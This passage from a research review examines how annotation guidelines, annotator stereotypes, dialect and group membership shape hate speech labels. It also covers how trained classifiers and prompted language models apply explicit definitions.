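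Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's judgements of violations. In every setting, classifiers trained on feature labels wrongly flagged more items than those trained on violation labels. For comments, training a small language model on violation labels instead of feature labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Keeping the feature labels and switching to a larger model raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. The results for comments varied a lot between models, and in some tests the gap was not significant.

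The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Similarly, participants without a definition in the study by Ross and colleagues wanted to ban far fewer tweets than they called hate speech. Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective API as a system trained on factual labels whose scores are used to enforce rules. If they are right, such a system will be harsher than people who apply the rule directly. One could object that a rule against obscene language has no exception for doubtful cases, so the lenient annotators are departing from it. In either case, the wording of the question affects the labels even when the rule stays the same.

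### From an annotator's stereotypes to a classifier's errors

Leniency is a bigger problem if annotators extend it to some groups more than others. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, looked for such differences in individual annotators, in a finished dataset and in classifiers trained on that dataset. They used the Stereotype Content Model from social psychology, which describes stereotypes of groups by warmth (traits such as friendliness and trustworthiness) and competence (traits such as capability and assertiveness).

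The first study recruited 1,228 American adults, of whom 857 passed the quality checks. They rated a typical member of each of eight groups (women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people) on eight-point scales. Ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness made up the warmth score, and a rating of intelligence was the competence score. Participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven for each group. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators disagreed. Their short definition described hate speech as language intended to attack a group's dignity by inciting violence or hatred, or by encouraging such incitement. It didn't list any groups or explain what counts as an attack on dignity.

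Participants found more hate speech against groups they considered competent. Each additional point of competence was associated with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top, and with 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Warmth had no significant effect on either. Davani and colleagues suggest that novice annotators protect groups they respect and tend to ignore attacks on groups they regard as incompetent. The study can't prove that the stereotypes caused the labels, and people may not report their stereotypes candidly.

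The second study used the whole Gab Hate Corpus, the source of those 56 posts. The corpus has 27,665 posts and 91,967 labels from 18 trained annotators. The researchers didn't have these annotators' views of each group, so they measured stereotypes in language instead. They took word vectors, lists of numbers that represent how words occur together, from a model trained on Wikipedia. A group's competence score was the average similarity between its name and 192 words about competence, and its warmth score was calculated the same way with 184 words about warmth. "Man" had the highest score for competence and "elder" the highest for warmth.

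Among the 5,535 posts that mentioned a group, annotators disagreed more when language portrayed the group as cold or incompetent. This fits the first study's result for competence. But posts about groups with low competence scores were more likely to have a majority label of hate, whereas the novices in the first study had given such groups fewer hate labels.

Davani and colleagues offer two explanations. The corpus's annotators were undergraduate research assistants, mostly young and liberal, whose training emphasised the consequences of hate speech for marginalised groups. This may have made them more alert to attacks on those groups. Alternatively, Gab users may write more hate speech about those groups. The first study had the same number of posts for each group, while the corpus reflects what people posted. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The second would also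 account for some of the disagreement. If most posts in a corpus aren't hateful, annotators agree easily on most of them, and they will disagree more often about posts on a group that receives more borderline attacks, whatever they think of that group.

In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus. Two were based on the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. The third, a support vector machine (SVM), used only weighted word counts. The researchers trained each classifier 100 times on a random 80% of the posts and compared its predictions on the rest with the majority labels. The table shows how the number of errors changed with each additional point of warmth or competence in the language-based scores.

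| Classifier | False positives, warmth | False positives, competence | False negatives, warmth | False negatives, competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −8% | −20% | −4% | −10% |
| RoBERTa | −4% | −14% | No clear change | +5% |
| SVM | −5% | −9% | No clear change | −9% |

All three classifiers wrongly flagged more posts about groups associated in language with coldness or incompetence. BERT and the SVM also missed more hate speech against groups with low competence scores, while RoBERTa missed slightly less. False positives were more common than false negatives. BERT's average false positive ratio across group names was 0.58, compared with 0.12 for false negatives. Its false positive ratio was 1.00 for "bisexual" and 0.03 for "Buddhist".

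The direction of these effects is more informative than their size. The highest raw competence score, for "man", was only 0.22, so a full point is hard to interpret. Some group names were also rare ("non-binary" appeared in 13 predictions across all 100 runs), which makes the extreme ratios unreliable. The runs also reuse the same posts, so the 553,300 predictions are not all independent.

The SVM made the same kind of false positives even though it wasn't built on a language model and so can't have brought in stereotypes from earlier training. At least part of the pattern must come from the labelled posts. The stronger effects for BERT and RoBERTa may reflect what these models had already learned, although the classifiers also differ in other ways. Within the labelled posts, the study can't separate the effect of biased labels from that of the sampling problem that Dixon and colleagues found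 with identity terms.

Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) give some further evidence in *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection*. They tested English and Portuguese classifiers on 300 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as "Gay men care more about fashion than anything else" and the same sentence about straight men. The classifiers gave the two sentences different labels in 8% of cases on average, with a range from 1% to 16%. A difference isn't always a mistake, because a rule that excludes dominant groups can require different labels. In the fashion example, however, human annotators considered neither sentence hate speech, but a classifier flagged the one about gay men and not the other.

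### Dialect

Annotators can also make assumptions about the person who wrote a post. Perspective API's definition of toxicity depends on whether a comment is rude or disrespectful, but speakers of different dialects have different ideas of rudeness. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. To speakers of African American English, the two sentences mean the same thing and are equally harmless.

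To find out how common this was, they used a model that looks for words typical of each dialect to estimate the dialect of tweets in two large datasets. In Davidson's dataset, the probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In a second dataset, of about 100,000 tweets, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The first wrongly called 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly applied the label "abusive" to 26% and 4.5% respectively. It also labelled 31% of hateful, abusive or spam tweets in white-aligned English as normal, compared with 4% of those in African American English.

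These figures don't show how much annotators contributed. Davidson and colleagues had collected their tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, which may have brought in tweets in African American English that contain reclaimed slurs. Sap and colleagues isolated the effect of annotators with an experiment in which three separate groups of workers labelled the same 1,351 tweets. The control group was told nothing about the author. The second group saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly.

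| Tweets in African American English | No information | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes", offensive to the annotator | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to think that a tweet could offend someone. Only information about race significantly changed how offensive they found it themselves. The tweets and questions were the same in every condition, so the instructions must have caused the differences. This is some of the clearest evidence that guidelines can counteract an assumption annotators would otherwise make. It's less clear that the new labels were right. Three quarters of the workers who reported their race were white, and some may have avoided calling tweets offensive for fear of seeming prejudiced.

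### Annotators from the targeted group

Researchers can ask members of a community to rate posts, instead of telling other annotators how that community speaks. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts that mention one of eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. The posts came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements, and many had an invented conversation around them. Three members of the mentioned group and three people outside it rated how toxic each post would be to that group.

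Outsiders and members of the group being discussed disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Overall, outsiders saw toxicity where group members saw none more often than the reverse, especially in posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often overlooked toxicity that Asian annotators saw. Disagreements were more evenly balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Because the direction of careful outsiders' errors varies by group, telling annotators to be stricter or more lenient would help some groups at the expense of others.

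The 27.5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because panels of three people often disagree by chance. If the share of people who would call a post toxic were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, alpha would be 0.33, which is close to what Suvarna and colleagues found for posts about Black, Asian, Muslim and Latino people. Two panels drawn from the same population would then reach different majority votes on about 26% of posts. The consistent direction of the disagreements for particular groups is better evidence that membership matters, and the ratings of members and outsiders did differ significantly.

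The effect on classifiers was modest. Suvarna and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on different labels and tested it on 669 posts, using the judgement of the group's members as the correct answer.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders only | 72.3% |
| Majority of both | 74.9% |
| Members of the group only | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on any human labels. Replacing outsiders' labels with group members' labels added 2.9 points, or about 19 posts, and the advantage over the combined labels was only about two posts. The test also favours group members' labels because it uses their judgement as the standard, so it doesn't show that a classifier trained on those labels would be better at applying a platform's rule.

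Language models now do some of the labelling too, and they have their own biases. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question and definitions that human raters had used for 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had some version of this bias. The definitions don't say that addressing someone is toxic, so replacing human raters with a model may remove one set of assumptions and introduce another.

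### Examples can introduce shortcuts

More detailed guidelines may not always help, because guidelines usually contain examples, and annotators may copy incidental features of them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, in which crowdworkers had written the questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a single word pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions the workers wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the resulting questions.

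The instructions seem to have caused this. Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without examples for two of the datasets, and the dominant pattern was much rarer in the questions written without examples. More examples didn't necessarily help. In five datasets the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions, and these datasets had used relatively many examples.

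Models trained on these patterns did worse on questions that didn't fit them. On seven of the datasets, the researchers trained a language model only on questions that fitted the pattern. Its average F1 score was 56 on new questions of that kind and 42 on others. The gap was smaller for a larger model, which scored about 55 and 50 on six of the datasets. When training included all the questions, the gaps shrank to 7% for the smaller model and 3% for the larger one. As with other shortcuts, a test set collected in the same way can hide the problem.

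In moderation, by contrast, annotators usually label existing posts and can't add a pattern to them. The result applies most directly to datasets whose annotators wrote the posts, such as the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset. Examples in the guidelines could still plausibly influence labelling, as they do in a language model's prompt. If every prohibited example contains a slur, annotators may conclude that a post without one is allowed. Parmar and colleagues recommend varying the examples, for instance by showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool.

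### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Röttger and colleagues argue that people hold different and valid beliefs about what is hateful, and that no objective truth settles every case, so disagreement among annotators isn't always a defect that better guidelines should remove. They cite findings that LGBTQ+ people and young adults are more likely than others to consider comments toxic. A majority vote can hide such differences and discard the views of minorities. In the descriptive approach, researchers keep every annotator's label and can train a model to predict how opinions are distributed or how a particular group would judge a post.

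This approach has practical problems. A handful of annotators can't represent a population, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that each post would need dozens or even hundreds. One study they mention collected labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 posts. When there is no correct answer, a real difference of opinion is also hard to tell from a careless mistake. And a platform must still choose whose opinion counts when it decides whether to remove a post.

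The people who write prescriptive guidelines make that choice in advance. They may suppress a minority's view before anyone has labelled a post, particularly if nobody from that minority helped write the guidelines. For example, a guideline that prohibits every slur would lead annotators to agree that reclaimed slurs are violations, and the high agreement would conceal the objection of the people who use them. But outsiders can read and challenge a written guideline, which they can't do with the private assumptions of three anonymous annotators.

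Röttger and colleagues consider either approach legitimate if it suits the purpose, but they criticise datasets that follow neither, including two of the most widely used. Davidson's definition relies on an author's apparent intent, and one of Waseem and Hovy's 11 criteria refers to a "problematic" hashtag. Such labels contain personal judgements, but each post has too few annotators to study those judgements properly. For a classifier that has to enforce a rule, the two approaches can also be used in sequence. A survey of annotators from different communities can show where their readings differ, as *ModelCitizens* does for eight groups, and the rule's authors can then decide those cases openly. Some gaps will still remain. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues expect that no set of guidelines can cover every post.

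## Do classifiers trained under explicit definitions learn what the definitions say?

A classifier trained on annotators' labels can learn a clause of the definition only from posts whose labels depend on that clause. In *DefVerify*, Khurana and colleagues checked how much of the definition is reflected in the labels and the trained classifiers for six widely used hate speech datasets.

### Checking a classifier against its own definition

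Khurana and colleagues first break the written definition into nine aspects, based on the *Hate Speech Criteria*: the target groups, the status of dominant groups, three kinds of incitement (to discrimination, violence and hatred), insults to a group, and three ways of referring to a group (by a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur). They then mark each aspect as included, excluded or unmentioned. They leave out the speaker because neither the datasets nor the test cases contain that information.

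Next they adjusted HateCheck's correct answers to match the definition. For instance, if the definition excludes dominant groups, attacks on white people count as non-hateful. They dropped the cases with altered spelling, leaving 2,968. They also assembled 285 cases that are offensive but not hateful, such as swearing and insults to individuals, because three of the datasets have a separate class for such posts.

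They then trained two pretrained language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each dataset, five times each with different random seeds. Because HateCheck cases are simple, they expected an accuracy of about 80% or more on every aspect that a definition includes or excludes, and had no expectation for aspects it doesn't mention. When a classifier fell short, they searched its training data for related keywords to see how many posts matched and whether similar posts had the same label.

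The number of aspects that a definition explicitly includes or excludes is a rough measure of its specificity.

| Dataset | Aspects settled, out of nine | Results on the adapted HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated | 8 | Good on most aspects, but flags attacks on white people, whom the definition excludes |
| Talat and Hovy | 8 | Poor on race, gender and nationality; correctly ignores excluded groups |
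| Measuring Hate Speech | 6 | Good on violence, but misses many attacks on all kinds of groups, including dominant ones, which the definition includes |
| Davidson | 3 | Good on violence, average on hatred and group insults |
| Founta | 3 | Average on hatred and group insults, with many false positives |
| HateXplain | 2 | Misses most hate speech |

Some of these failures have little to do with the definition of hate speech. When Khurana and colleagues removed the offensive class from the Davidson, Founta and HateXplain datasets and retrained the models, accuracy rose on most aspects, apparently because the models had been labelling hateful cases as offensive. For most datasets, the researchers also had only the definition in the published paper, not the full annotation guidelines, so the definition they tested may have differed from the instructions annotators received.

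### Two clauses about dominant groups

The guidelines of the Dynamically Generated dataset exclude men, white people and heterosexuals as targets of hate speech. The classifiers followed this rule for men but not for white people. In the training data, Khurana and colleagues found 746 posts containing the word "white" that were labelled hateful and 394 that were not. Many of the posts labelled hateful express white superiority and so attack other groups, which makes the label correct under the definition.

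About 65% of the posts with "white" were therefore hateful, compared with 54% of the whole dataset and 46% of the 376 posts with "man". A classifier could learn from correct labels that "white" is a sign of hate. To learn the exclusion, it would need posts that attack white people and are labeled non-hateful. Khurana and colleagues did not count how many of the 394 posts were like this.

The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus includes attacks on dominant groups in its definition of hate speech, but classifiers trained on it missed attacks on men. Of the 528 training posts that mention men, 120 (23%) were labeled hateful, slightly below the 26% for the whole dataset. The labels were also inconsistent, since one post that called men trash was labeled hateful and two others were not. The severity of the insults may have played a part, because the labels come from a cut-off on a score that runs from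 supportive speech to calls for genocide.

In both datasets, the classifiers' behaviour matches how often a group's name appeared in hateful posts better than the clause about dominant groups. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it rests on a few keywords and nobody retrained the models with different posts about white people or men. Khurana and colleagues describe the keyword search as a starting point and recommend methods that trace a prediction to particular training examples.

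### The same aspects, different classifiers

The Talat and Hovy dataset (Talat formerly published as Waseem) is the one that Wiegand and colleagues criticised for its many tweets about football. In *DefVerify*, the definitions for this dataset and the Dynamically Generated dataset have the same entries for all nine aspects. Classifiers trained on the two datasets also scored similarly on held-out posts from their own dataset, with a macro-F1 of roughly 0.80 to 0.83, apart from one failed training run. But on the adapted HateCheck, classifiers trained on one dataset did well and those trained on the other did poorly, so an explicit definition is not enough to ensure that a classifier learns what the definition says.

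The comparison only records whether a definition mentions an aspect, so the two definitions may not be equally explicit. The Dynamically Generated dataset came with extensive guidelines that describe five types of hate and list 29 identities to focus on. Talat and Hovy's 11 criteria refer to "a minority" without saying which groups are minorities, and they require annotators to judge whether criticism is well founded. Their dataset also covers fewer kinds of group. But the researchers adjusted the correct answers for the difference in groups, and the classifiers still did badly on racism and sexism, the two offences the dataset was built for.

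*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) also calls Talat and Hovy's definition precise, because it tries to list every case that annotators should consider, and calls Davidson's definition vague. The paper recommends that future datasets use definitions more like Talat and Hovy's. Such definitions may well help annotators, but Talat and Hovy's didn't give classifiers trained on this dataset the examples they needed.

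In a keyword search, only 0.8% of the training posts mentioned "trans", and two of those were labelled sexist. The word "black" appeared in 64 posts, of which 11 were labelled racist. The first of the 11 labelling criteria is the use of a sexist or racial slur, but variants of the n-word and the f-word occurred in only two posts. Several sexist tweets contained phrases such as "I'm not sexist" or "Call me sexist", which a classifier could use as a shortcut. Some posts were also mislabelled, such as "A woman must be obedient", which was labelled racist.

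The classifiers labelled most racist test cases as sexist, which counted as an error. This result is somewhat less bad than it looks, because a platform that only needs to know whether a post is hateful would count those cases as correct. But the dataset's sampling problems are well known. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) uses only the dataset's hateful tweets, mixed with other datasets, to limit the influence of particular authors and topics.

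### What else could explain the better dataset?

The Dynamically Generated dataset has 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful, while Talat and Hovy's has 16,914, 32% of them hateful. Khurana and colleagues tested whether size and balance matter by retraining fBERT on subsets of the larger dataset. When they used about 14,000 training posts in the original proportions, results were only slightly lower. When they used 1,687 hateful and 15,184 non-hateful posts, the classifier did much worse at finding hate speech in other datasets, but its HateCheck results did not fall significantly, even though this subset had well under half as many hateful training posts as Talat and Hovy's dataset. Neither size nor balance can therefore explain the gap on HateCheck, although balance affects performance on other datasets.

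Shared authorship is another possible explanation. Vidgen and Talat helped create both the Dynamically Generated dataset and HateCheck, so the two may share a notion of hate speech and a style of writing. But shared authorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only 0.05% of the dataset matches HateCheck cases, classifiers trained on it also did well on datasets by other people, and Talat also co-wrote the dataset that produced poor classifiers.

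The remaining factor is how annotators constructed the posts. Besides labelling existing posts, they wrote new ones to fool a classifier, along with contrasting versions in which a small edit changes the correct label. These pairs provide posts that a shortcut and the rule would label differently. The invented example had only five such posts in 1,000, whereas a contrastive dataset contains many by design. Khurana and colleagues suggest that this method reduces false positives and false negatives, but they did not test it separately from the guidelines.

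Research on sexism provides some evidence that the choice of examples matters. In *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues collected 764 statements from psychological questionnaires about sexism and related attitudes. From a core set of these questionnaires, they derived a codebook with four categories of sexist content, such as stereotypes and the endorsement of inequality. They added categories for sexist phrasing because a message can be sexist without expressing an opinion about women, such as "who asked you?" followed by a gendered insult. Crowdworkers used the codebook to label old and new tweets. They also made minimal edits to sexist messages to remove the sexism.

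Classifiers did much worse on the edited messages, even when these came from the same kind of data they were trained on. Samory and colleagues conclude that the classifiers relied on a very narrow set of linguistic markers. Adding edited messages and more varied data to the training set made them more robust and better at handling new sources. People used the codebook to decide which edits would change a label, but the improvement came from adding the examples to the training set.

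### Do similar definitions make classifiers transferable?

Khurana and colleagues ran each fBERT classifier on the other five test sets and measured the share of hateful posts it found. The classifiers showed no pattern of working best on datasets with definitions similar to their own, though they should have if definitions largely determined what they learned. The classifier trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset found 67% of the hateful posts in Talat and Hovy's test set, but the one trained on Talat and Hovy's dataset found 6.9% of those in the Dynamically Generated test set.

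Similarity between two definitions is the same in both directions, so it can't explain a tenfold difference between them. Some of the misses are correct under Talat and Hovy's definition, which doesn't cover attacks on gay or disabled people. But the Dynamically Generated dataset's annotators focused on women, black people and Muslims, among other identities. The classifier trained on that dataset also found 95% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, although the two datasets' definitions disagree about dominant groups.

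The next table gives the range and average of each classifier's recall on the other five datasets.

| Training dataset | Aspects settled, out of nine | Posts labelled hateful | Range of recall | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated | 8 | 54% | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79 |
| Founta | 3 | 5% | 0.11–0.60 | 0.39 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 6 | 26% | 0.05–0.54 | 0.28 |
| Talat and Hovy | 8 | 32% | 0.07–0.49 | 0.27 |
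| Davidson | 3 | 6% | 0.03–0.53 | 0.26 |
| HateXplain | 2 | 30% | 0.00–0.25 | 0.14 |

The datasets other than Dynamically Generated provide little evidence that more specific definitions improve transfer. Founta's definition specifies only three aspects, yet its classifier came second. But six datasets are too few to rule out a relationship, especially since they differ in many other ways.

Recall also does not measure false positives, so a classifier that flagged every post would score 1.00. A training set in which more than half the posts are hateful encourages a classifier to flag more, which may be why transfer suffered in the unbalanced version. *Studying Generalisability across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) likewise reports that adding more non-abusive posts to imitate reality can harm generalisation. However, the Dynamically Generated classifiers did not flag indiscriminately,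 and correctly accepted 81% to 96% of the 285 offensive but non-hateful cases, depending on the model.

### The names of categories

A category's name is an even weaker guide to its contents than its definition. Fortuna and colleagues compared six datasets in 2020 by turning each message into a word vector and averaging the vectors in each category. "Hate speech" in Davidson's dataset was close to "identity hate" in a set of Wikipedia comments but further from hate speech in Talat and Hovy's dataset. Talat and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to the Wikipedia category "toxic" than to "misogyny" in another Twitter dataset. Although the Wikipedia scheme treats insults and obscenity as subtypes of toxicity, 301 comments labelled as insults and 317 labelled as obscene were not labelled "toxic".

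Word vectors reflect topics as well as concepts, so two datasets can look different because one contains more tweets about sport. Fortuna and colleagues found that the racist tweets in Talat and Hovy's dataset were the most homogeneous category, and took this as a sign that the category was well defined. But nearly all of these tweets came from a single account, so the homogeneity could instead reflect one person's style and interests.

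Fortuna and colleagues also ran Perspective API on the datasets. It separated hate speech from harmless messages better in Davidson's data than in HatEval, a dataset about women and immigrants, and it did worst on the Wikipedia comments. They conclude that each dataset has its own version of hate speech. Part of the difference in F1 scores arises because F1 tends to be lower when the category is rare. Davidson's dataset has about one hateful tweet for every three harmless ones, while about 90% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless.

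A later study by Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021), *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, examined transfer directly. According to Khurana and colleagues, it found that the model and the nature of the category were decisive, and that a classifier's score on its own dataset indicated how well it would generalise. The two datasets with matching definitions are an exception to the last finding, since their classifiers scored similarly on their own datasets but very differently on others. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* is more pessimistic, arguing that researchers have severely overestimated how well existing models generalise.

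### Training on many definitions at once

These studies used small models or simple word vectors. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) trained a more recent language model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on 36 English datasets with about 650,000 examples. The prompts named a category, for example by asking whether a text was hateful, but generally didn't define it. The researchers tested the model on 17 tasks from nine datasets. They also trained nine more versions, each without the training examples from one of those datasets.

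The average score rose from 50.4 before training to 56.4 when the model trained on all the other datasets, and by about another 14 points, to 70.3, when it also trained on examples from the dataset being tested. Those examples may have taught the model the dataset's unwritten definition, but they also taught it the dataset's topics, its style and, for some tasks, categories that appeared nowhere else.

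In six tasks, the model did worse after training on the other datasets than before any training. Three of these tasks involve deciding whether a text has a specific target. According to Edman and colleagues, HatEval's guidelines count only individuals as targets, while other datasets also count groups. A model that learned from the other datasets would therefore give wrong answers on HatEval while applying their definition correctly. The researchers note that the share of targeted texts could also be a cause, since it is 51% in HatEval but 85% and 88% in the two other datasets.

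Putting each dataset's guidelines in the prompt might resolve such conflicts. But Edman and colleagues warn that if the wording never varies, a model could use it to identify the dataset and recall how that dataset is usually labelled, without applying the rule. They suggest paraphrasing the guidelines to prevent this.

### The missing experiment

The datasets in all these comparisons differ in more than their definitions. A direct test would have annotators label the same posts under a vague guideline and an explicit one. Researchers would then train the same model on each set of labels and check both classifiers for shortcuts. No published experiment appears to have done this.

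The closest study, *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), varied the layout of the task instead of the guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for labeling 3,000 tweets from Davidson's dataset. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. In one layout, annotators judged hate speech and offensive language on a single screen. In the other four, they judged them on separate screens, either tweet by tweet or by labeling all tweets for one category before starting on the other, and the order of the categories varied.

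The share of hate speech labels was lowest, 26.8%, with the single screen and highest, 33.5%, when annotators judged all tweets for hate speech first. The researchers trained BERT ten times on the labels from each layout and tested the classifiers on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, ranged only from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech and from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language. Classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others.

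For hate speech, the classifiers also agreed with each other more than the majority labels did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 to 0.84 for the predictions and 0.48 to 0.60 for the labels. Training probably averaged out much of the random disagreement. Kern and colleagues did not repeat a layout with new annotators, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement between layouts was chance. A vague guideline could have a larger effect than a layout if it leads many annotators to make the same mistake, because training doesn't average out shared mistakes.

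Röttger and colleagues varied the detail of the guidelines but didn't train classifiers on the labels, while Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers but varied the question annotators were asked instead of the guidelines. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports that relabelling three toxicity datasets with a scheme that allows several labels per text doesn't guarantee better agreement between annotators. The claim that explicit guidelines reduce shortcuts thus combines separate evidence that guidelines affect labels and that labels affect classifiers.

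The missing experiment could easily produce a misleading null result. In the invented example, a clause about counter-speech would correct three labels out of 1,000, which might make no measurable difference to a classifier even if annotators followed the clause perfectly. Researchers would need to include many posts whose labels depend on the guideline, such as denunciations, reclaimed slurs and attacks on dominant groups. They would also need to test both classifiers against the same correct answers and collect a second set of labels under each guideline to measure how much classifiers differ by chance.

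## Does a more detailed definition in the prompt change what a language model flags?

A prompted language model receives the rule directly, so it doesn't have to learn a new clause from labelled posts. But it may keep using the notion of hate speech it learned in training. Even if a more detailed definition changes the model's labels, the change may come from the new wording rather than the new requirements, and the new labels may be worse.

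### Separating a definition from its wording

To measure the effect of a definition's requirements apart from its wording, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of one concept. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The share of texts whose label differs between two definitions $d$ and $d'$ is

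$$\delta(d,d') = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbf{1}\left[y_{u,d} \neq y_{u,d'}\right]$$

Here $U$ is the set of texts, $y_{u,d}$ is the label of text $u$ under definition $d$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two labels differ. Definition sensitivity is the average of $\delta$ over all pairs of competing definitions. The researchers also reworded some definitions without changing their requirements. The paraphrase floor is the average of $\delta$ over pairs of wordings of the same definition. If definition sensitivity is close to this floor, switching definitions changes the labels little more than rewording one does, and the model is probably relying on its own notion of the concept.

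The study covered six concepts and three models, and each model could answer "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". The table shows the results for hate speech and, for comparison, protest.

| Concept | Model | Definition sensitivity | Paraphrase floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Hate speech | Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Hate speech | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
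| Protest | Gemma 4 31B | 39.5% | 5.6% |
| Protest | Qwen 3.6 27B | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Protest | Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

The protest results are good evidence that current models apply the definition they receive. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, dropped labour strikes from the 2024 edition of its definition. When the researchers replaced the 2021 edition with this stricter one, Qwen changed 284 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 8 the other way.

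For hate speech, definition sensitivity was about twice the floor in every model, and the gap was statistically significant. The four definitions came from Davidson et al., Waseem and Hovy, Founta et al., and de Gibert et al. The sensitivity percentages are small, but the models labelled only 2 to 20 of the 600 comments (0.3% to 3.3%) as hateful. Almost all the rest were harmless under any definition, so changing the definition could not have affected their labels.

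An invented example shows how much instability such small figures can hide. Suppose a model labels 12 of the 600 comments hateful under each of two definitions, and the labels differ on 18 comments, or 3%. Only 3 comments are then hateful under both definitions and 21 under at least one, so the definitions disagree about 86% of the comments that either would prohibit. If two wordings of one definition also produce 12 hateful labels each and differ on 8 comments, or 1.3%, they disagree about half of the 16 comments that either would prohibit. More generally, if two definitions flag shares $a$ and $b$ of all texts and every label is either hateful or not, the disputed share of the flagged texts is

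$$\frac{2\delta}{a+b+\delta}$$

Mamaev and colleagues don't report this figure, and their third label, "indeterminate", complicates the calculation. Qwen gave that label to 1.8% to 5.2% of the comments, often more than it labelled hateful, so some of its disagreements may be about whether a comment contains enough information to judge.

The comparison between protest and hate speech is also uneven, because the researchers deliberately included borderline cases of protest but drew the hate speech comments at random. The small effect for hate speech therefore doesn't show that models respond less to definitions of hate speech. A sample with many attacks on dominant groups, quoted insults and reclaimed slurs would be a better test.

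### Building a definition from parts

Definition sensitivity measures how many labels change but not whether they improve. To find out which details help, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements and combined most of those elements into new definitions. Each element was worded the same way every time, so prompts differed only in which elements they contained.

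The base definition covers content with malevolent intentions towards a group or individual, motivated by inherent characteristics attributed to the group. The researchers first added longer descriptions of the form of communication, the target and the abuse. They then took the best version for each model and dataset and added a list of characteristics and clauses about consequences, exceptions and implicit hate.

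They tested three small models on HateCheck and on samples from the Dynamically Generated dataset and the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus. Each test set had 3,901 texts, 68% of them hateful. The table shows macro-F1 on HateCheck, out of 100.

| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 78.6 | 72.2 |
| Base definition | 80.0 | 78.2 | 74.9 |
| Base with all longer descriptions | 80.1 | 75.5 | 76.2 |
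| Best version so far, with list and exceptions | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| Best version so far, with list and implicit hate | 77.4 | 80.7 | 75.7 |

With its best definition, Flan-T5 scored 1 to 4 points higher than without one, depending on the dataset. The longer descriptions contributed only 0.5 to 1.4 points of that gain, and the later clauses added nothing more. The model's answers were unstable, however. Without a definition, it gave the same answer in all three runs for only 70% of the HateCheck cases.

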